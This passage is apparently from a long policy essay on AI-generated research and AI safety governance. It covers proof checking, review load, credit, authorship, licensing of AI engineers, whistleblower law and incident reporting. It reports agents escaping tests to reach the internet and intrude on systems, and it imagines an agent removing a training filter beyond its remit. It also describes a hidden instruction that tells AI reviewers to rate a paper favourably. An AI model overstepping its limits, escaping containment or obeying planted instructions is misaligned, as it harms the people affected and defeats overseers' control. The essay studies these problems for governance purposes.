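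Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch still matters because mathematicians often borrow a lemma or a method from a proof without needing its final theorem. Anyone who borrows the four-derivative lemma relies on something that Lean has not checked.

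Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. The result concerns the worst case, and most papers are far from it. In practice, mathematicians resolve an ambiguity by asking the author what she meant, but readers of these manuscripts cannot do that.

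Lean also can't check whether a result matters or whether anyone can learn from it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". If the proof is correct, rejecting the paper would have meant losing a valid result because of bad writing.

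### How mathematicians have responded

Some were delighted. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the October release the start of a new era. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that the result on the Riemann hypothesis would instantly earn a human the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

Twenty-five holders of that medal had already signed a statement on 11 September saying that companies harm mathematics when they treat its open problems as benchmarks, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. OpenAI then helped set up an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group urged companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, the prompts and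 the computing used, and not to turn discoveries into marketing. OpenAI published quickly and gave average computing figures, but withheld the model's name, the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body with a reported 752 members, went further and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports its complaint that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's first request, that companies not test their internal models on advanced problems at all. The association's members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so the call was unsurprising. A boycott would remove the people best able to find the errors.

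OpenAI did the opposite with its next big claim. On 26 October it said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which is whether a theory behind much of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Like a journal, the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. But OpenAI announced the result before the review was finished, which a journal wouldn't do. It would have been better to wait, or to publish the proof with the announcement so that anyone could look for mistakes.

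Journals have had few decisions to make about the 722 manuscripts because OpenAI published them elsewhere. Journals will have more to decide when mathematicians submit papers that build on them. An editor could reasonably require these mathematicians to prove every result they borrow or find a Lean proof of it.

### What happens to checking when output rises

Most research, unlike a proof, can't be judged simply valid or invalid, and the evidence on AI's work in such research is less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the six-point scale that conferences use.

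The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the original authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Within ten hours, the agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with over half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

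Two papers are too few to show how well agents do in general. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this because ordinary conference review is erratic. In experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, two committees reading the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. So a developer could send dozens of machine-written papers to a conference like this and advertise the one that got in.

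He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied how an organisation checks work when there is suddenly much more of it. In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

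| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The company reached its target, but the number of reviewers grew far more slowly than the number of changes, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Reviewers coped mostly by approving changes without comment. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests quality did not collapse. But the reversal rate does not measure slow damage, such as code that nobody understands any more. The company bought AI tools without limits and developers chose when to adopt them, so other companies might see smaller gains.

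When people do review AI-written code, they seem to work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings can hold if people review AI-written code less often but find more to discuss when they do.

Referees of scientific papers may react like the company's engineers. They are under the same pressure to finish, and a quick approval looks the same in the record as a careful one. A bad result is also harder to undo than an engineer's change, because other papers may have built on it before anyone notices.

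### Who gets the credit

OpenAI has had trouble with credit before. In October 2025 one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that the list's keeper had missed. In August 2026 the company published ten new results, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

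The October manuscripts appear to cite more generously. Toyo Keizai mentions an analysis in which the most-cited person was Osamu Fujino, a geometer at Kyoto University, with 120 citations in 37 papers. A citation credits someone's useful work, but it doesn't replace the discovery they might have made next. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says the release wiped out the research programmes of many younger colleagues, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

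A dispute over an enzyme system raises a harder question about credit, because Claude may have learned from researchers who were already studying it. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

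Either account could be true. The group may have known the system well without seeing what Claude saw, or it may have told Claude most of the answer. If a human colleague had read the group's unpublished findings and then announced a discovery about the same enzymes, the group would expect co-authorship, or at least an acknowledgement. Researchers enforce that expectation through reputation, because few people confide in a colleague who has betrayed someone's trust. A model has no such reputation to lose, although its developer does.

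The developer's records of the conversations would show what the group told Claude and what Claude added. Such records are more reliable than people's memories, so these disputes ought to be easier to settle than disputes between people. But one party holds the system's internal records, so a neutral expert chosen by both sides should be able to read the relevant ones.

Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge have made a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof, alleging that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Even if they are wrong, the suspicion is harmful. Willison quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that even a rumour of someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising ideas.

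### Who may be an author or an inventor

Most publishers do not accept an AI as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, expects an author to contribute substantially, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to answer for the work. The committee tells journals not to list a chatbot as an author because it cannot answer for the work. People who use AI must disclose it and take responsibility for what it wrote.

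Since 2023, the preprint server arXiv, where most mathematicians post papers before peer review, has required everyone who signs a paper to accept full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them. The machine learning conference NeurIPS lets authors use any tool but holds them responsible for the whole paper, and asks them to describe any AI system that was an important part of their method.

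These rules work well when a person uses AI to do part of a job. For a machine's proof, they exclude some authors but don't specify who the author should be. OpenAI put its own name on the Navier–Stokes paper. A company can be sued if someone suffers a loss, but a reader who is confused by part of the proof needs a person who can explain it. The rules also give people a reason to exaggerate their contribution, since a paper with no qualifying author has no obvious place in a journal.

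American patent law has the same gap, with more money at stake. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. The US patent office replaced its February 2024 guidance on AI in November 2025. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. The test is whether a person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. The earlier guidance used a test for joint inventors to decide whether a person working with AI had contributed enough. The office now uses that test only when there are several human inventors.

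Under this guidance, a chemist who designs a molecule and uses AI to predict its properties is the inventor. If she asks an agent for a molecule that blocks a certain protein and it returns a finished design, she had a goal but may not have conceived the invention. If she didn't conceive it, there would be no inventor and no valid patent. The office normally accepts the names on an application, so the problem may go unnoticed until a competitor challenges the patent in court and demands the chemist's records. Companies therefore have a reason to keep a person involved in the design, or to keep poor records of who did what.

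### Experiments that no person designed

Developers do much of their AI research privately, where no editor or patent examiner asks who did it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means the fourth level on the company's scale of AI involvement, at which humans still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they could overestimate or underestimate another model's contribution. The growth is therefore more informative than the exact figure, provided the method stayed the same.

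The figure does not contradict what Kirgis and colleagues found. An agent can lead a project that aims to raise a score, because the score shows whether the work is succeeding. Developers have many such projects, but nobody outside these companies knows what share of their progress depends on open-ended projects, at which the agents failed. OpenAI has also published data on what its agents contribute to its research. It calls the measurements preliminary and thinks the law should require companies to track this progress publicly.

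Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a model's training more efficient and goes home. Overnight the agent designs 50 experiments, one of which removes a filter that kept the model from learning about hacking. In the morning the researcher reads in a one-page summary that training is 4 per cent faster. She did not design the experiment and may not know about the filter, and her manager approved only a budget.

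The liability rules already discussed would make the company responsible for harm to anyone outside it. Inside the company, the researcher is the best candidate to hold responsible, since she chose the goal and could have limited what the agent was allowed to change. That would be fair only if she had the time and tools to review the experiments. In the software company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without writing a comment, and such an approval does not show that anyone understood the work. The proposed audits of AI-led model development could reveal how often this happens, but only after the experiments had run.

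Ethics review would often miss research that an AI agent runs on its own. American ethics boards review research on people mainly when the federal government funds it or when a company needs the results to get a drug or device approved. The main federal rule also defines a human subject as someone about whom an investigator gathers information or biological samples. In 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum to see whether they changed people's minds. The university could give the principal investigator a formal warning. If an agent ran the same experiment to learn which arguments persuade people, no investigator would have applied to a board, and the people in the forum might never find out.

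Biosafety review has a similar limit. Under the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a committee at each institution reviews certain work with modified or synthetic genetic material, and a principal investigator is responsible for doing it safely. The guidelines cover only physical material, so an agent could design thousands of genetic sequences without any committee seeing them. A committee would become involved when somebody wanted to make one. Even then, a private company might not need approval, because the guidelines bind only institutions that receive NIH money for such research.

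Organizations that give agents access to laboratories or the public could require both kinds of review, instead of relying on investigators to seek it. A laboratory that takes orders over the internet could refuse an agent's order unless it came with an approval and the name of the person responsible. A developer could require approval before giving an agent an account that lets it contact the public. One approval could cover a range of similar experiments, so that a committee would not have to review each one separately.

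### Which repairs would help

Telling readers that AI did the work is the easiest remedy, and journals already require it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research on open-source projects that links policies on AI use to more disclosure and more extensive review, although projects that take review seriously may also be the most likely to adopt such policies. Disclosure alone did little to help readers of the 722 manuscripts, who knew from the start that a model had written them. They would have learned more from the prompts and the failed attempts. Careless authors may also fail to disclose that they used AI. Retraction Watch reports that an analysis by Maxim Topaz and colleagues found that one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Journals could catch most of these false citations with software before a referee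 sees the paper.

Machine-checkable evidence would save referees the most time in mathematics, if an expert also confirms that the formal statement matches the claim. In other fields it proves less, because reproducible code shows that an experiment gives the reported numbers but not that the experiment was worth running. Kirgis and colleagues found that one agent had written a single script to reproduce all of its results, but the paper was still a clear rejection.

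Limits on submissions can work where one institution decides what to accept. Since September 2025 NIH has accepted no more than six grant applications a year from each principal investigator, after finding that one had sent more than 40 in a single round. In October 2025 arXiv stopped taking computer science surveys and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them easy to write. But a limit would not have stopped OpenAI, which published on its own GitHub page. A limit could also hurt a productive human group more than a company that can publish wherever it likes.

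Paying referees is affordable. At $100 an hour, the 43,320 hours would cost about $4.3 million, less than a third of the $15 million in computing that Buckmaster and Alpöge allege OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes alone. But money has a modest effect on referees. When the journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some referees $250, about 53 per cent agreed to review, compared with 48 per cent of those offered no payment. The paid referees' reports came a day sooner but were no better. For some proofs, perhaps only a dozen people in the world can judge the argument, and they have other work. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on its results. These will help more if the experts choose which results to study.

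AI reviewers can be run in any number, and they find real problems. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare the Navier–Stokes lemma with its Lean code, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study raised many of the human experts' objections but buried them among trivial ones, and the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Because both papers reviewed in that study were bad, it could not show whether a stricter AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

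Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Retraction Watch describes a paper with an instruction for any AI to review it favourably, hidden in a graph in tiny letters of the same colour. The safest use of AI so far is to help human referees. Organisers of the 2025 ICLR conference gave AI-generated feedback to randomly selected reviewers, 27 per cent of whom revised their reviews.

The most useful repair would be to have a named person read each paper and take responsibility for it. OpenAI could have assigned each manuscript to a mathematician, who would sign it only after understanding the argument, checking the citations and comparing any Lean statement with the text. At 30 hours per manuscript, this would have taken 21,660 hours, or about 13 people working for a year. OpenAI would have published more slowly, delaying some true results. But the company that chose to produce the papers would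 have been responsible for checking them, and readers who got stuck would have had somebody to ask.

A signature means little if one person signs 700 papers, so journals should publish how many each person has signed that year. The same rule would suit research inside an AI developer. The person who starts an agent's run would sign for the limits on what the agent may change before the run begins. That person would also sign for the experiments the agent ran, before anyone uses the results.

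## Professional duties of the people who build and test AI

The person who signs off on an AI agent's run also works for a company that wants the results. Older professions have long dealt with this conflict. A structural engineer can refuse to approve an unsafe bridge and tell her employer that approving it might cost her the licence she needs to work anywhere. An AI engineer has no such licence at stake, so she can't use that argument when she refuses to start an unsafe test, and her employer can ask someone else to start it.

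A profession adds four things to ordinary law. Its members must show they are competent before they may practise. Their duty to the public comes before their duty to an employer. Their peers can discipline them, even if nobody sues. And they tell each other about their mistakes so that, for example, one hospital can learn from an error at another.

AI engineering has only the beginnings of professional duties. Universities teach the subject, but a company may let anyone build a frontier model. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a code of ethics that puts the public good first, and it can expel members who break the code, but engineers don't need to be members to get a job. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* proposes a pledge called the Hinton Oath. An oath may make people take their duty more seriously, but it doesn't help an engineer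 whose employer hasn't taken one. Developers share some information about dangers, though mostly through company channels.

### Licensing AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession. Universities would make safety, security and ethics compulsory in AI degrees, which very few do now. Congress would create a federal licensing board, on which practising engineers would not have a majority. The board would define what counts as AI engineering, test applicants, and work with professional associations on detailed technical standards. It would also investigate complaints from colleagues and the public, and impose penalties ranging from extra training to loss of the licence.

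Sharma's best example of professional discipline comes from the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had approved a design change verbally, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this excuse and held that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product. The rule would have suited the Claude tests, where Anthropic and Irregular had different beliefs about whether the machines were online.

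Sharma argues that courts will not judge AI engineers by the standard for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional, until the engineers have a licence and binding rules. In an ordinary negligence case, a court can find that a whole industry was careless, as one did with tugboats that had no radios. In a malpractice case, a court generally defers to the profession's customs, as expert witnesses describe them. An engineer who had followed a respected practice would not be liable for a bad result, but one who had ignored it would be, and could not use a contract to escape liability to third parties.

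Malpractice liability would give engineers a good reason to refuse dangerous orders, because an employer cannot expect them to commit malpractice. Employers would probably pay for their malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give employers their own reason to avoid such orders. But malpractice law defers to professional custom, which is risky in a young field. Several frontier developers ran tests in 2026 that turned out to have a way onto the internet, so an engineer who ran one could have argued that she was following custom, and the law might have protected her better than a company attacked during her test.

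### Four objections to a licence

The law professor Bryan Choi doubts that a professional standard suits AI engineers, because the field is new and has not agreed on how to do the work. Sharma replies that this is the reason to create a profession, since having to write standards would force the field to mature. The history of software engineering favours Choi. Schneier notes in *Licensing AI Engineers* that people have argued about licensing software engineers for decades. The ACM opposed licensing in 1999, partly because it thought the field's knowledge was too immature. A national licensing exam for software engineers opened in 2013, but the organisers dropped it a few years later, after 81 people had taken it. Most software engineers could work without the licence, so a compulsory exam would have attracted many more, but the examiners would still have needed to know what to test.

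Sharma models the standards on the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years. If AI engineers had started a similar manual six years ago, they would have begun before ChatGPT existed. Engineers could agree much sooner on a few narrow rules, such as that someone other than the person running a hacking test should check that the test machines cannot reach the internet.

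A licence would also keep some people out of the profession. The economists Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared areas on either side of US state borders and estimated that licensing reduces the supply of labour in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent on average. Sharma concedes that some licences are absurd, since cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She proposes limiting the profession's control of the board and letting competition authorities police it. This would prevent the worst abuses, but preparing for even a fair exam takes time, and AI safety is already short of qualified people.

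Engineers and their work can also move abroad. A doctor has to be near the patient, but a team in London or Beijing can train a model that Americans use the same day. A federal board could bar unlicensed engineers from building products for the American market, but it would struggle to find out who had built them, and it could do nothing about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

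The most serious objection to licensing engineers is that companies make the important decisions. No single engineer decided how OpenAI would test its models in July, and managers let the evaluations resume after the warning on 5 July. If engineers alone had licences, the board could discipline only the people with the least power. The person who approves a test therefore needs a licence most, even if she is a vice president.

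Sharma's proposal also leaves a gap by covering commercial products but not research laboratories, on the grounds that a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. That exception would probably have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. A better first step would be to license only the few people at each developer and test firm who may approve a dangerous test. That would keep very few people out of the field, and examiners would need to agree only on how to contain and stop an agent.

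### Who may raise the alarm

Until a licence exists, an engineer who reports her employer to outside authorities depends on whistleblower law, which bars employers from punishing people who report certain dangers or wrongdoing. California's SB 53 (text at FindLaw) has covered frontier developers since January 2026. Congress is considering a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

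| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
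| To whom | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can act |
| Remedy | Damages, legal fees and court orders against retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages, including legal fees |

Other employees in California can still report breaches of SB 53 under the state's general whistleblower law. The large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on their reports, and inform directors every quarter.

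Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had wanted to warn the government in late May, when one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. For SB 53 to protect her when she reported the danger, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that it came from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* predicts that this threshold will deter people, because it is hard to estimate how much harm a new kind of risk might do. She would have been safer if she could point to a promise in OpenAI's published safety framework that the company was breaking, since that would break the law.

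The federal bill would suit her better because it sets no threshold for the number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the "substantial and specific danger" standard has protected federal employees for decades. She would still have to explain why a few messages between agents were dangerous to the public.

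Neither law clearly protects someone who warns the victim. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. If an employee had written to the Australian agency herself on the tenth day, she would not have been writing to any recipient the table lists, unless a court counted a foreign benefits agency as a regulator. AIWI, which has proposed changes to the federal bill, wants to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Congress should also add the affected organisation to the list of protected recipients, since it can often act fastest and a private warning does less harm than a public one.

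Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof in such disputes once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The federal bill takes its burdens of proof from a law that protects airline workers who report safety problems.

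The remedies matter because AI staff can lose a great deal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A state fine would be small by comparison. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes, so the employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat to the company.

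The federal bill has not become law. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, and it was still pending in early November. He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

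### Outside testers

SB 53 does not protect contractors from retaliation. An amendment removed them from the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. LawAI adds that companies that evaluate models are not protected either, although developers often use outsiders to look for dangers. A contractor who works full time for one developer might still persuade a court that she is an employee.

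The federal bill covers individual contractors, and its definition of an employer is broad enough to include a test firm, so it would bar Irregular from punishing an employee for reporting a leaky test to the government. But the bill does not expressly protect the firm itself. If Irregular reported Anthropic, Anthropic could probably end the contract, and Irregular has few other possible clients. Congress could fix this by forbidding developers to drop a test firm for making a protected report.

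Test firms deserve this protection because they see more than any single developer. Anthropic, Google and Meta each knew about their own tests, while Irregular worked for all three and alerted the affected developers in late July. If a confidentiality clause had prevented those alerts, each developer would have had to find the fault alone.

### How pilots report near misses

Whistleblowing is for people whose employers won't listen. Most mistakes are less dramatic, and the people who make them may be glad to report them if they won't be punished. People in aviation learned the value of such reports after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same on that approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system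 for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the scheme the next year. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes the names and returns a slip that proves the date of the report. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided the mistake was unintentional and the FAA has not found another violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

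NASA has received about two million voluntary reports and used them to issue thousands of alerts about hazards such as confusing charts and runway markings. Nobody can say how many crashes this has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft and training also contributed, and voluntary reports don't show how common a mistake is.

Such a scheme collects near misses like OpenAI's warnings in May, but not events that do real damage, like the attack on Hugging Face. The immunity would be harder to copy. Pilots report to protect their licences, while AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employers. A scheme for engineers would therefore need whistleblower protection more than a regulator's promise of immunity.

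Companies fear lawsuits and penalties. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) quotes Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, warning that companies might hide their systems' weaknesses if a report automatically brought punishment. Congress could bar courts from using near-miss reports as evidence but let victims prove the same facts from other records. This protection should not cover incidents with a victim, because a developer could then gain immunity for a break-in by reporting it.

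AI developers also have commercial reasons to share less than pilots do. A pilot loses nothing by warning rival airlines about a hazard, but a developer that describes how its agent got out of a test may reveal what its next model can do, how the company trains it, or where its security is weak.

### What the developers have set up since July

The main developers had already agreed in March 2025, as members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But a test machine with an open internet connection is not a weakness in a model, so it does not fit these categories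 well. Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that it had not received sufficient warning through the Forum.

A newer scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), fits better. An alliance led by Nvidia proposed it on 4 August 2026 to collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses involving AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that the draft also calls for prompt warnings to affected organisations and bars any single vendor from controlling the findings. The alliance had more than 120 members by August, but Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them at its launch in July. Without those three, the exchange would miss many of the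 most useful reports.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) relays a report that the three companies want to set up an independent Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set benchmarks for their public safety commitments and might help developers test models before release. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects joint standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. The body could still be useful without Meta, but it would have no authority over that company, which has already had an incident.

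Competition law is another obstacle. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Amodei wants the government to issue a narrow waiver, while OpenAI thinks its safety talks do not need one. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control and some other threats. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that their text has gone into the defence bill. Sharing near misses should be easier to defend than a joint slowdown, because telling a rival about a leaky test does not reduce what either company sells. An explicit exemption would still help, since cautious lawyers may otherwise advise companies to say nothing.

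### Whether new norms are forming

Companies sometimes act responsibly before any law requires it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, although several places already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by developers, victims and government testers. The best evidence of a professional norm in 2026 is that Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed what it found, when it could probably have kept quiet.

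Google found similar break-ins in the same month but did not tell the public until September. The two developers' different responses show that AI developers have no settled norm of public disclosure.

OpenAI has also been inconsistent in disclosing incidents. It came forward within days about the attack on Hugging Face, which the company had already made public, but took a month to come forward about the Medicare intrusion, which nobody in Australia had noticed. The Medicare intrusion did less damage, which may explain some of the delay, but a professional duty to warn should not depend on whether the victim already knows.

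The companies also paused some of their work. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in riskier training. Such pauses cost money and delay work while rivals carry on, so they are better evidence of commitment than statements are. But both followed embarrassing incidents, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Just over three weeks later, an agent in training escaped again, and the company announced a wider pause.

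Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival developer Cohere, suspects a commercial motive behind the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports his argument that such calls could let these laboratories write the rules for everyone else and keep their lead. This may explain some of their enthusiasm for joint standards, but it explains the pauses less well, because a company that unilaterally stops training gives up part of its lead.

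The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" is useful because it comes from employees, whose views may differ from their companies'. Signing a letter is most informative about someone's views when it carries a personal risk. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. By mid-September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI themselves favoured pacing AI development, so their employees could support the idea without openly defying them. A letter also can't show what its signatories do at work, since someone who sincerely wants slower progress may still forget to check a network connection.

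The misconfigured tests were ordinary failures. They show that the staff were not yet in the habit of checking, but they do not show that the staff were indifferent to safety. A few months of better conduct under intense public attention cannot prove that the habit has formed.

Records not written for publication would be better evidence. An auditor could ask how many tests a developer's staff had stopped in the past year, how many of those turned out to be harmless, and what happened to the careers of the people who stopped them. If a developer has run 100,000 tests and cannot name a harmless one that an engineer stopped, its engineers are probably afraid to stop tests.
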